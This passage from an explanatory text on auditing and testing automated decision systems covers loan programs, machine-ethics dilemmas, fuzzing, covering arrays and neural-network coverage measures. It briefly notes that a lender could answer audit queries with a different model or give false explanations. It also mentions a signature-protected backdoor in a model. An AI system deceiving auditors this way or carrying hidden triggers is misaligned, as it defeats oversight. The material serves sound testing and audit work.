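Yadav and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a particular input, such as an applicant's age, ever changes the decision. An auditor who doesn't know the method can try random pairs of applications that differ only in age. If age changes the decision in one pair out of 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs, the same number as for the loan program's fault.

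Now suppose the lender uses a weighted score and explains each decision with a counterfactual, the closest application that would get the opposite decision. A single query is then enough to find the relative weights. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so each input changes in proportion to its weight. If the closest approved application has 0.6 more income, 0.2 less debt and the same age, income has three times the weight of debt, and age has no weight.

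For a decision tree, the explanation can be the list of questions that led to the decision. The auditor changes one answer at a time to explore new branches. Suppose the loan program's first question is whether the applicant is in the top income band, the second is whether the account is in the newest band, and the third is whether the application came by phone. The explanation for an ordinary applicant shows a "no" to the first question. Changing that answer reveals the second question, changing the second answer reveals the third question, and changing the third answer, in the fourth query, reaches the faulty rule.

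Yadav and colleagues tried this on trees trained on real data. For one tree with 188 nodes, their auditor needed 11 queries on average to find that the tree used a person's gender, while random testing needed 248. For the largest tree trained on credit data, the figures were 54 and 905. The auditor saved few queries on a forest cover dataset, where random testing needed only 9 to 17.

These results assume the lender answers truthfully. If the lender answers every query with a model other than the one being audited, the auditor cannot tell. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can query a supposed counterfactual and then look for a closer one. But that can take so much computing that random testing without explanations may be better.

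### One set of dilemmas for three ethical systems

Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, has often used the same kind of test for very different methods. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems. Some ranked duties, some added up benefits and harms, and a few compared new situations with precedents. Over half of the publications reported no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a worked example. About half of the rest reported tests, and the others gave formal proofs. The field had no benchmarks and no agreement on what counted as correct output.

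Nallur found that many builders used ethical dilemmas instead, and counted a system as successful if it resolved the dilemma in a particular way. But an evaluator might write a hundred dilemmas in which a car must either go straight or swerve and hit fewer people.

- A system that adds up harms multiplies both numbers of people by the same weight, so the weight makes no difference. The hundred dilemmas show that it can compare two numbers, and nothing about how it weighs injury against delay or damage.
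- In a system whose highest duty is to hit nobody, both options break that duty. All hundred dilemmas test what the system does in a tie.
- A precedent-based system might match every dilemma to the same stored case or each one to a different case. The evaluator can't tell how much the set covers without seeing the precedents.

Knowing the methods a system might use helps testers choose better test cases. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must decide whether to give way to an ambulance. They set the harm of hitting a person at 2, blocking the ambulance at 1 and damaging another car at 0.5. Three versions of the car could work as follows.

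The harm-summing car chooses the option with the smaller total harm. The car with ranked duties puts not hitting anyone first, giving way to ambulances second, and not damaging cars third. It treats each duty as simply kept or broken, and looks at a lower duty only if the options tie on the higher ones. The precedent-based car compares three features: whether giving way means driving on the pavement, whether that would hit anyone, and how many parked cars it would damage. It has two stored cases, the first two in the table, and follows the one that differs from the current situation on the fewest features.

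| Situation | Harm-summing | Ranked duties | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way damages one parked car | Gives way (0.5 against 1) | Gives way | Gives way |
| Giving way means hitting a pedestrian on the pavement | Blocks the ambulance (2 against 1) | Blocks the ambulance | Blocks the ambulance |
| Giving way damages three parked cars | **Blocks the ambulance** (1.5 against 1) | Gives way | Gives way |
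| Giving way hits five people on the pavement; staying in lane hits one person in the road | Stays in lane (10 against 3) | **Gives way** | Stays in lane |
| Giving way means driving over an empty pavement, harming nobody | Gives way (0 against 1) | Gives way | **Blocks the ambulance** |

All three cars agree in the first two situations, the sort of conflict a designer would probably think of first. In each of the other three, one car, shown in bold, chooses differently from the other two. The harm-summing car holds up a patient to spare three parked cars. The car with ranked duties hits five people instead of one, because both options break its highest duty and the choice then depends on the ambulance. The precedent-based car needlessly blocks an ambulance, because an empty pavement differs from the stored pedestrian case on only one feature and from the parked-car case on two.

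These failures match the weaknesses that Tolmeijer and colleagues list for each approach. Adding up harms raises the question of whether many small ones should outweigh a large one. Rules can conflict or be too imprecise, and a precedent-based system has to extend its cases to situations that differ in ways that may or may not matter. An oracle for the three situations is also fairly easy to provide, since most people would agree on the right decision without solving a famous dilemma.

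### Generating tests from an ethical theory

Akintunde and colleagues propose automating this kind of work. An evaluator writes an ethical theory in a form that a program can apply. For duties, the program assigns a value to each action and passes the system if the system's last action was worth at least as much as the ideal action, within a small margin. For consequences, the program adds up the effects of the whole sequence of actions on everyone involved. For virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it shows, the program compares the system's behaviour with recorded behaviour of an ideal agent, such as a model driver.

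A search program then looks for situations where the system clearly violates the theory, or where two actions have nearly the same value. It also tries to cover different combinations of conflicting actions. People affected by the system review some of the verdicts, and the program adjusts the theory when they disagree. The cycle ends when they accept the verdicts, even if the system still fails tests.

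This is an initial proposal without experiments. Its tests come from the theory used to judge the system, so they may miss faults that come from the system's own method. An oracle that adds up harms using the values above would mark the harm-summing car's decision to block the ambulance for the sake of three parked cars as correct, because it would make the same calculation. Only the human reviewers could catch the mistake, and only if they saw that case.

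In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan report that the field has no agreed standard for evaluation. They know of no one who uses the existing machine-ethics test sets except the teams that built them. They criticize the focus on dilemmas and suggest checking basic competence, for example whether a household robot will leave its task to stop a child falling downstairs. That is also a good test for a planner, because an objective that rewards only finishing the task would favour ignoring the child.

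They add that a shared test has to work for systems that represent the world differently. The ambulance cases, for instance, must specify how many cars are damaged, so that the harm-summing car can be tested, and whether the pavement is used, so that the precedent-based car can be. A chatbot test must also test the decision that matters. A chatbot may correctly say that making a sexual image of a former partner is wrong, but the evaluator still has to check whether it refuses to make one.

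About a quarter of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed combined several approaches. A common design follows rules and adds up consequences only when the rules conflict. The evaluator should test such a system in situations where it switches from one method to the other. Suppose the ambulance car ranks its duties but adds up harms when both options break the highest duty. It now decides well in all five situations in the table. But suppose both options hit one person and giving way also damages three parked cars. The harms then total 3.5 for giving way and 3 for staying in lane, so the car again blocks the ambulance to protect parked cars.

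## Dividing inputs into cells and testing edges and combinations

An evaluator who can read a system's rules or code can divide the possible inputs into cells, which are groups of inputs the system treats alike, and test one input from each cell. To find the cells, the evaluator follows every path through the program and notes the conditions an input must meet to take that path. All the inputs that meet those conditions form one cell.

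Here is a simplified version of the loan program. Its bands run from 1 to 10, and account band 1 is the newest.

```
def decide(income, account, channel, debt):
    if income == 10 and account == 1 and channel == "phone":
        return "approve"
    if debt >= 7:
        return "decline"
    if income >= 4:
        return "approve"
    return "decline"
```

The special rule at the top is the fault, because the bank's policy is to decline every application that the rule approves. The code has four paths, which give four cells.

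| Cell | Conditions | Decision | Share of possible applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special rule | Income 10, account 1, by phone | Approve | 0.1% |
| High debt | Special rule doesn't apply; debt 7 or more | Decline | 39.96% |
| Ordinary approval | Special rule doesn't apply; debt 6 or less; income 4 or more | Approve | 41.94% |
| Low income | Debt 6 or less; income 3 or less | Decline | 18% |

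Four tests cover the four cells, and the test for the special rule reveals the fault. Random testing needs 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

### Both sides of every cut

A cut is a value at which the program starts to treat inputs differently. Tests in the middle of a cell rarely reveal a misplaced cut. Suppose the bank's policy is to decline applicants in debt band 8 or above, but the programmer typed 7. Only applicants in band 7 get the wrong decision, so tests in bands 3 and 9 both pass.

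The evaluator should therefore test just below and just above each cut, and choose the other fields so that this cut alone determines the decision. For the debt cut, that means two applicants with income 5, one in debt band 6 and one in band 7. For the special rule, the evaluator can start with an application that meets all three conditions and has debt in band 8, which the program approves. Changing the income to 9, the account to 2 or the channel to "branch" turns the approval into a decline, which confirms all three cuts.

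Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) point out in *Proportional sampling strategy* that faults in a program's conditions typically produce strip-shaped failure regions. The strip can be very thin. If the program read debt in pounds and the cutoff was £1 too low, random tests would almost never include an affected applicant, but a test at the cutoff would find the fault immediately.

Reading the code won't reveal a rule that the programmer forgot. Suppose the policy bars lending to anyone with four or more missed payments, but the code never checks missed payments. The "ordinary approval" cell then contains both correct and incorrect approvals, and nothing in the code shows where to divide it. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call missing logic the most common programming mistake and consider cells based on the specification especially good at detecting it.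 The evaluator should therefore also derive cells from the policy and combine them with those from the code. This splits "ordinary approval" at four missed payments, and a test on each side reveals the omission.

Nobody can read the cuts in a learned classifier, but an evaluator can search for them. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) describes searches for pairs of inputs that are within a chosen distance of each other but get different outputs. One way to find a pair is to start from an approved and a declined application and repeatedly halve the distance between them, as in the search for a weighted score's flip point. Zhu and Bayley automated their searches and tried them on 48 models trained with eight learning algorithms. The pairs show where the classifier's cut is, but a person has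 to judge whether it should be there.

### Symbolic execution

Most programs have too many paths for a person to trace. In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program with symbols in place of actual values. At each branch, the tool follows both directions and records the condition for taking each one. The conditions along a path make up its path condition. A program called a solver then searches for an input that satisfies the path condition.

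In the loan program, the path condition for the special rule is

income = 10 and account = 1 and channel = phone,

and a solver finds a matching application almost instantly. If it proves that no input meets a path condition, the cell is empty and the evaluator can ignore it.

If the bank's policy is also available as code, the tool can search for an application that the program approves and the policy declines. If the solver proves that no path contains an application on which the two disagree, the program follows the policy on all ten billion applications, and the evaluator doesn't need tests to establish this.

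Hamlet and Taylor similarly concluded that testers can't generally expect to have perfect cells. They imagined grouping inputs by both the program's output and the required output. If one test from every non-empty group succeeds, the program is correct. But the tester would have to know whether groups such as "approved but should be declined" are empty, which amounts to knowing whether the program is correct.

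Symbolic execution becomes impractical when there are too many paths. Twenty independent "if" statements in a row produce 2^20 paths, or more than a million, and loops can produce many more. A common compromise is to test each condition as both true and false without trying every path. Some conditions are also too hard to solve. To trigger the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, for example, the solver would have to forge a digital signature.

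### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on a very large number of generated inputs instead of solving its conditions. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns "true" for only one 32-bit number. A solver can work out the number from the condition, but a random input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching it.

A coverage-guided fuzzer improves on random inputs by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. It starts with a collection of sample inputs, called seeds, and repeats these steps:

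1. Choose a seed and decide how many variants to make. One widely used fuzzer, AFL, bases this number on how long the seed takes to run, how much code it reaches and when the fuzzer created it.
2. Change the seed at random and run the program on the result.
3. If the program crashes, save the input as a failure.
4. If the input reached new code, add it to the collection of seeds.

The last step lets the fuzzer build up a rare combination one condition at a time. The loan program checks the special rule's three conditions in order, so an application with income 10 reaches a check that other applications don't. The fuzzer keeps that application, and only the account band and channel remain to be matched. Suppose the fuzzer always works from its newest seed and sets one of the ten fields, chosen at random, to a random value. Each condition then takes about 100 tries, so all three take about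 300, compared with an average of 1,000 for fully random applications.

The saving is much larger for rarer inputs. If a program compares a 32-bit number one byte at a time, a fuzzer that changes one random byte per try needs about 4,100 tries to match all four bytes. But if the program compares the whole number at once, a nearly correct guess reaches no new code, so the fuzzer does no better than random guessing unless it has other help.

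A wrong loan approval doesn't crash the program, so the fuzzer wouldn't detect it. The evaluator could write the lending policy as an automatic check. Otherwise, the loan officer can review the applications that the fuzzer saved for reaching new code. There will be few of these, and one will trigger the special rule if the fuzzer has run long enough.

Fuzzing has found many faults in conventional software. Ichikawa describes the 1990 study that introduced the term, in which Miller and colleagues fed random characters to 88 Unix programs and made 25–33% of them crash or hang. By March 2025, OSS-Fuzz was continuously fuzzing more than 1,000 open-source projects. Ichikawa's fuzzer tracks coverage in an operating system and the firmware beneath it at the same time, and found a previously unknown vulnerability.

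Knowing the input format also helps. In another study that Ichikawa cites, fuzzers that altered existing PNG image files reached on average 24% as much code as fuzzers that built files from the format's specification. For the loan program, a fuzzer should at least be given the valid range of bands, 1 to 10, or it will spend most of its time on applications that the program rejects as invalid.

### Whether dividing the inputs finds more failures

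Testing one input per cell can work better or worse than testing at random, depending on how the failures are spread among the cells. If a share θ of all inputs fail, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

Now suppose the evaluator divides the inputs into cells, and a share θ_i of the inputs in cell i fail. If the evaluator draws n_i tests at random from each cell, the probability of finding at least one failure is

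1 − ∏(1 − θ_i)^(n_i),

where the symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the cells. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used these formulas to work out when cells help.

Suppose a program fails on 1% of its inputs and the evaluator can run ten tests. Ten random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The table shows what happens with one test in each of ten cells.

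| How the cells divide the inputs | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| Ten equal cells, with all the failures in one of them | 10% |
| One cell contains all the failures and nothing else | 100% |
| Nine tiny cells have no failures, and one huge cell has all of them | About 1% |

With ten equal cells, a tenth of the inputs in the faulty cell fail, so the single test there has a 10% chance of finding a failure, which is hardly better than random testing. With nine tiny cells, the evaluator uses nine of the ten tests on a very small part of the input space, leaving only one for the part that contains the failures.

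Hamlet and Taylor argued that dividing inputs into cells seldom helps much in practice. They built on a simulation by Duran and Ntafos with 25 cells. Each cell had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on nearly every input, and in the other cells the program failed on at most 4.9% of inputs. On average, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of the 25 cells. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of cells, the number of tests and the failure rates, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as using cells. Making the cells more uniform made little difference.

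Testing by cell had a clearer advantage over random testing when the failures were in places that random tests rarely reached. When Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone cells smaller, testing by cell found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%, compared with 68% and 58% without this change. They concluded that dividing the inputs helps only if it directs more tests to the areas where failures are likely.

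They also warned against treating a clean result in every cell as strong evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, a thousand random tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the program's overall failure rate. To get the same bound for each of 20 cells, an evaluator needs a thousand such tests in every cell, or 20,000 in total.

However, these comparisons use failure rates that an evaluator doesn't know before testing. Chen and colleagues describe a 1999 result by Gutjahr that accounts for this uncertainty. If the evaluator expects the same failure rate in each of k cells, and the actual rates vary independently, then testing by cell can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

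The arrangement with nine tiny cells and one huge one shows why. Suppose each cell corresponds to a rule, and each rule has a 1% chance of being wrong for every input it covers. Ten random tests will almost certainly all fall in the huge cell, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a fault. Ten tests with one in each cell have a 9.6% chance, because they check all ten rules.

The loan program is much closer to this example than to the simulations, because its special rule covers one application in a thousand and is wrong for every application it covers. Hamlet and Taylor's criticism therefore matters most when an evaluator has weak grounds for the choice of cells, as with an even grid over the input space, and less when the cells come from rules that are each likely to be either right for every input they cover or wrong for every one.

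### Sharing tests among the cells

In what Chen and colleagues call proportional sampling, an evaluator gives each cell a number of tests proportional to its size. They report proofs that this method is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are, and that no other way of dividing the tests among cells guarantees this for every program.

The guarantee follows from a standard inequality. Let p_i be the share of all inputs in cell i, so the cell gets n · p_i tests. The probability that every test misses the failures is

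[∏(1 − θ_i)^(p_i)]^n.

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the cells' success rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and here the arithmetic mean is 1 − θ. So the tests miss all the failures with probability at most (1 − θ)^n, which is the probability that random testing misses them all.

Exact proportions are often impossible. The loan program's special rule covers 0.1% of applications, so its share of 100 tests would be a tenth of a test. For such cases, Chen and colleagues propose running one test in every cell, then giving each further test to the cell with the fewest tests relative to its size. The special rule gets one test at the start and no more until the total reaches about a thousand.

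This procedure also removes most of the disadvantage in the table's worst case. If each of the nine tiny cells contains 0.1% of the inputs, the procedure gives 91 of 100 tests to the huge cell and finds a failure 60% of the time, compared with 63% for random testing.

Proportional sampling usually brings only a small gain over random testing. In a study of published programs with planted errors, dividing the inputs into equal cells and running one test in each was about 7.5% more effective than random testing on average, with improvements ranging from almost nothing to 27%. Chen and colleagues recommend proportional sampling to evaluators who know nothing about where the failures are, and don't claim it is the best choice for those who do. An evaluator who has read a rule that looks wrong should run extra tests on it.

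Finding the cells also takes time that the evaluator could spend on more random tests. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compared random testing with an ideal method that tests each cell exactly once, at c times the cost of a random test. They asked how long each method takes to test cells that together contain a share x of all inputs. Random testing is faster on average if c is greater than

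1 / (e · x · (1 − x)),

where e is about 2.718. For a share of 90%, the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a test from the ideal method must take less than 41.

In the simulations, the ideal method often had to take considerably less time per test than this to stay ahead. But it could take more when there were a few huge cells and very many tiny ones, as there often are in a program with many exceptions. The time for each test also includes checking the answer. The loan officer needs five minutes per decision with either method, so the formula would allow about 15 minutes of analysis for each cell.

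### Combinations of fields

Some faults occur only when several fields have particular values at once, and the evaluator may not know which fields those are. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t fields, where t is usually between two and six.

The loan program has ten fields, which form 120 groups of three. Each group has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of values, so there are 120,000 three-field combinations to cover. Each test covers one combination from each group, or 120 in total, so covering all 120,000 takes at least 1,000 tests. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, some overlap is unavoidable and real covering arrays may need two or three times the minimum.

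An array of 3,000 tests is certain to include the combination that triggers the loan fault, while 3,000 random tests have a 5% chance of missing it. The random tests would also miss about 5% of all other three-field combinations, or roughly 6,000.

Covering only pairs of fields takes far fewer tests. Kuhn and colleagues mention a tool that covers every pair for 20 fields of ten values each in 180 tests. But those tests can include at most 180 of the 1,000 combinations of income, account and channel, so they would have less than a one in five chance of finding the loan fault.

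The choice of t depends on how many fields real faults involve. Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and compared them with earlier studies. None of the failures needed more than six conditions. An earlier study of 109 medical device recalls whose records showed what had triggered the failure found that testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the faults. The most complex fault needed four conditions.

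LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that single values caused about 40% of the failures in a web server and pairs caused another 30%. Combinations of up to three values accounted for almost 90%. Kuhn and colleagues describe a famous failure with a simple trigger. The network of the USS Yorktown, an American warship, crashed after someone entered a zero in a database field and the software tried to divide by it.

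NIST reports that in several studies, tests covering all combinations of four to six fields detected every fault that exhaustive testing found, but warns that this is not guaranteed. The failure data include only faults that someone noticed and could explain, and a fault that takes seven conditions to trigger would be among the hardest to notice. Kuhn and colleagues also expect the method to work less well for software whose failures depend on a sequence of events. The studies covered conventional programs, so they don't show that the same limit applies to a neural network, which may combine hundreds of inputs in every decision.

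Covering arrays become much smaller when the evaluator knows the cuts. The special rule checks only whether the income is in the top band, whether the account is in the newest group, and whether the application was made by phone. These three checks have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of results. The table shows how many tests the evaluator needs to be sure of finding the loan fault, assuming for simplicity that the program divides each field into just two groups.

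| What the evaluator knows | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Only that the fault involves three fields | At least 1,000, and perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Which three fields, but not their cuts | 1,000 |
| The cut in every field, but not which fields combine | About a dozen |
| The three fields and their cuts | 8 |

Knowing the cuts saves far more tests than knowing which fields combine, so an evaluator who can get only one of these from a developer should ask for the list of thresholds and categories. The cuts also make it practical to test combinations of more fields. Covering every combination of six fields takes at least a million tests if each field has ten values, but the minimum falls to 64 if the cuts divide each field into two groups. These savings are real only if the cuts are correct, so the evaluator also has to check the cuts.

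### Code coverage as a guide

Testers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests execute. If a thousand random applications never trigger the loan program's special rule, a coverage report will show the unused line, and the evaluator can write a test for it.

High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good. The four tests from the first table execute every statement in the simplified loan program, but they could still miss a debt cutoff that is one band too low. They could also fail to reveal that the rule on missed payments was left out, because coverage measures only code that exists. Böhme and Paul point out that tests can execute every statement and branch and detect every deliberately planted fault without guaranteeing that the program is correct.

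Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and counted how many artificial faults each set detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was only low to moderate. Stricter measures of coverage did not predict fault detection any better. This agrees with an earlier theoretical result, cited by Chen and colleagues, that a stricter coverage requirement doesn't necessarily find more faults than the weaker one it includes.

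Testers can also use coverage to decide which existing tests to run first. The order matters when tests are slow, as with some industrial simulations that take up to an hour each. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-Box and Black-Box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Arrieta, 2025) compared ways of ordering 120 to 150 tests for each of six simulated control systems, including those for a car's electric windows and brakes. Each system had 6 to 96 artificial faults, and an order scored well if its tests detected them early.

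Six white-box methods ordered the tests by their coverage of the simulation model. Five black-box methods used only inputs and outputs. One started with the tests whose outputs oscillated most, and another chose tests as different as possible from those already run.

The best white-box method beat the best black-box method on four systems, lost on one and tied on one. But the differences were small, and the best possible order scored at most 1.9% higher than the best method on any system. Arrieta also chose the best method of each kind after seeing the results, which an evaluator with a new system can't do. Henard and colleagues' earlier comparison on C programs also found little difference between the two kinds.

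On three of the larger systems, the best white-box method started with the tests that covered the most decisions in the model, even if earlier tests had already covered the same ones. Arrieta suggests that executing a faulty part once is often not enough to make it fail. Methods that looked for new coverage at every step usually took more than two minutes to order the tests, while the black-box methods took a few hundredths of a second at most. An evaluator who only needs to order existing tests therefore has little reason to negotiate for access to the code.

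## Using a neural network's internal activity to pick tests

Code coverage is almost useless for choosing tests of a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. If the bank replaced the loan program with a neural network, the code would multiply the ten fields by learned weights, add up the results and repeat this for each layer, whatever the application contained. A faulty special rule would be in the weights rather than in a line of code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input ran all the code of most of the networks they tested.

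The main substitutes for code coverage are the share of neurons the tests activate, the distance between a test's activations and those from training, and the uncertainty in the network's output.

### Neuron coverage

A neuron is a unit in the network that computes one activation. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

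In one example, a network of eight neurons tells cars from faces. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a second picture activates four of the same neurons and one new one, coverage rises to 6/8, or 75%. The idea is that tests which leave neurons inactive also leave some of the network's learned behaviour untested.

Their tool, DeepXplore, creates tests in these steps:

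1. Take an image that several networks, trained separately for the same task, all label "car".
2. Pick one of the networks at random, and a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Use gradients to change the image so that the chosen network becomes less likely to answer "car", the other networks become more likely to, and the neuron's output rises.
4. Repeat the change until the networks disagree, then keep the image as a test.

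The disagreement serves as an oracle, because at least one of the networks must be wrong. It can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share, the same weakness Butler and Finelli found in programs that vote. The user can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as darkening the whole picture. In one case, a slightly darker image of a road made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

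DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, at about one per second on a laptop. Its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. But these results don't show that coverage helped find the errors, since the tool was also searching directly for disagreement.

Tests with full coverage can still miss a fault. Suppose a loan network has three neurons. One outputs 1 for the top income band, another for the newest account band and the third for the phone channel. The network wrongly approves an application when all three output 1. Three applications that each meet a different condition activate every neuron, so coverage is 100%, but none of them triggers the fault.

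Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures in 2018, which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines formally. Most of them use the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data. Suppose one neuron's range was 0 to 10, and three tests make it output 1, 3 and 12.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Multisection coverage with five sections | Fifths of the training range that the tests reach | 2 of 5 |
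| Boundary coverage | Regions below and above the training range | 1 of 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | Only the region above the training range | 1 of 1 |
| Top-k coverage | Whether the neuron is ever among the k most active in its layer | Depends on the other neurons |

None of these would reliably catch the loan fault either, because they look at one neuron at a time. An evaluator could instead count combinations of active neurons, much as a covering array counts combinations of fields. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million groups of three, each with eight on–off patterns, which makes about 1.3 billion patterns to cover. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) left such measures out of their study of language models, *Antidote or Placebo?*, because the computation they require grows too fast.

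### Surprise adequacy

Kim and colleagues introduced surprise adequacy in 2019. It measures how far an input's activations are from those the network produced on its training data. The evaluator tests the most surprising inputs first, on the theory that a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike the ones it learned from.

For a classifier, the distance-based version is

surprise = a / b,

where a is the distance from the input's activations to those of the nearest training example in the class the network predicts, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest training example in any other class. Suppose the evaluator records two neurons, and the network approves an application whose activations are (3, 4). The nearest approved training example is at (0, 0), so a is 5. If the declined example nearest to (0, 0) is 10 away, the surprise is 0.5. Another approved application at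 (6, 8), with the same nearest example, has a surprise of 1 and gets tested earlier.

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training examples fill the space around the input's activations and takes the negative logarithm of that density. A density of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.7, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

Both versions require the training data as well as the activations. They can also miss a fault that the network learned from that data. If the bank's records contained many wrongly approved phone applications, another one would produce activations similar to those from the training data and get a low score.

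### Uncertainty in the output

A classifier's last layer usually produces a probability for each class. Feng and colleagues proposed DeepGini in 2020, which uses only these probabilities:

DeepGini = 1 − Σ p_c², summed over every class c.

The score is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when the classes share it equally. Two simpler scores are one minus the highest probability, and one minus the gap between the two highest. The table shows all three scores for a network that sorts insurance claims into fire, flood and theft.

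| Probabilities | DeepGini | 1 − highest | 1 − gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

All three scores rank the claim in the first row last. DeepGini ranks the third row highest, the gap score ranks the second row highest, and the second and third rows tie on highest probability.

These scores require less access than the other measures, because the developer only has to share the output probabilities. *MetaSel* (2025) classes them as black-box methods and calls them among the most effective and widely used ways to order tests. But they need grey-box access under the definitions of Casper and colleagues.

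### What comparisons found before 2025

Doubts about neuron coverage came early. Li and colleagues warned in 2019 that structural coverage could mislead testers. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage had only a limited correlation with robustness. Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned in 2020 whether raising neuron coverage was a meaningful aim in test generation, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reports the same doubt.

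In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared 39 ways of ordering tests on four classification tasks. They trained 100 networks for each task so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky training run. They tested each network on an ordinary test set and a harder one that also contained corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors. A random order scores about 50%, and an order that puts the failures earlier scores higher.

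The first figure in each cell of the table is for the ordinary test set, and the second is for the harder one. The last column gives the time needed to order the handwritten-digit tests.

| Order of tests | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs | Film reviews | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active neurons first | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 | 11 s |
| Most neurons above their training range first | 51.3 / 70.4 | 49.7 / 59.6 | 50.3 / 49.9 | 51.3 / 50.0 | 37 s |
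| Highest distance-based surprise first | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 | 1,060 s |
| Highest DeepGini first | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 1 s |
| Lowest top probability first | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 1 s |

DeepGini did no better than using the highest probability alone. The two had to tie on film reviews, which have only two classes. With two classes, DeepGini equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the higher probability, so both methods put the tests in the same order. Surprise also found failures early, though not as early, and took about a thousand times as long on the digits.

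Neuron coverage mostly scored close to random or worse. On film reviews it scored 26.5%, so running the same tests in reverse order would have scored 73.5%, as good as DeepGini. Tests that activated fewer neurons therefore tended to fail more often there, which is the opposite of the assumption behind coverage. An evaluator could discover this only by checking some answers first.

Weiss and Tonella also corrected a bias in the earlier evidence for DeepGini. Feng and colleagues had tested it on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Most of these attacks stop as soon as the network rates a wrong class slightly more probable than the right one. The probabilities are then close together, so an uncertainty score finds the failure easily. DeepGini scored over 98% on adversarial examples for the digits task, but 87.8% on the set with corrupted images.

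### Coverage in language models

The networks in these comparisons were small by current standards, and most classified images. Ren and colleagues tested seven kinds of coverage on language models, including Llama-2, BERT and T5. They began with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, then added 5,000 slightly altered versions. The alterations left the model's answer correct in one condition and caused an error in the other. If coverage were sensitive to errors, it should have risen much more in the second condition.

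Coverage rose by nearly the same amount with harmless changes as with harmful ones. For decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time, boundary coverage rose by 0.216 with the harmless changes and 0.221 with the harmful ones. Plain neuron coverage with a high threshold showed the largest difference, rising by 0.019 with the harmless changes and 0.041 with the harmful ones. With a low threshold, it was useless for BERT because the original texts had already activated every neuron.

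Coverage was a better indicator of how varied a set of tests was. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small subset of them. For classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. It was also usually higher for a set with two classes of text than for a set of the same size with one.

They then guided a fuzzer by these measures instead of code coverage. The table shows how many errors it found among 10,000 generated texts.

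| Guidance | Errors found |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The 15 extra errors found using neuron coverage could easily be due to chance. Changes guided by the combined measures exposed 29% more errors than unguided changes, but took about four and a half more minutes of computing. The extra time may be worthwhile if a program can check the answers, but the test texts were deliberately altered, and the gain might differ on customers' inputs.

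### Choosing varied inputs without looking inside

If coverage mainly reflects variety, an evaluator may be able to measure variety directly from the inputs. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) did this in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* for 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input. They tested the templates on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, closed models whose activations they couldn't have used.

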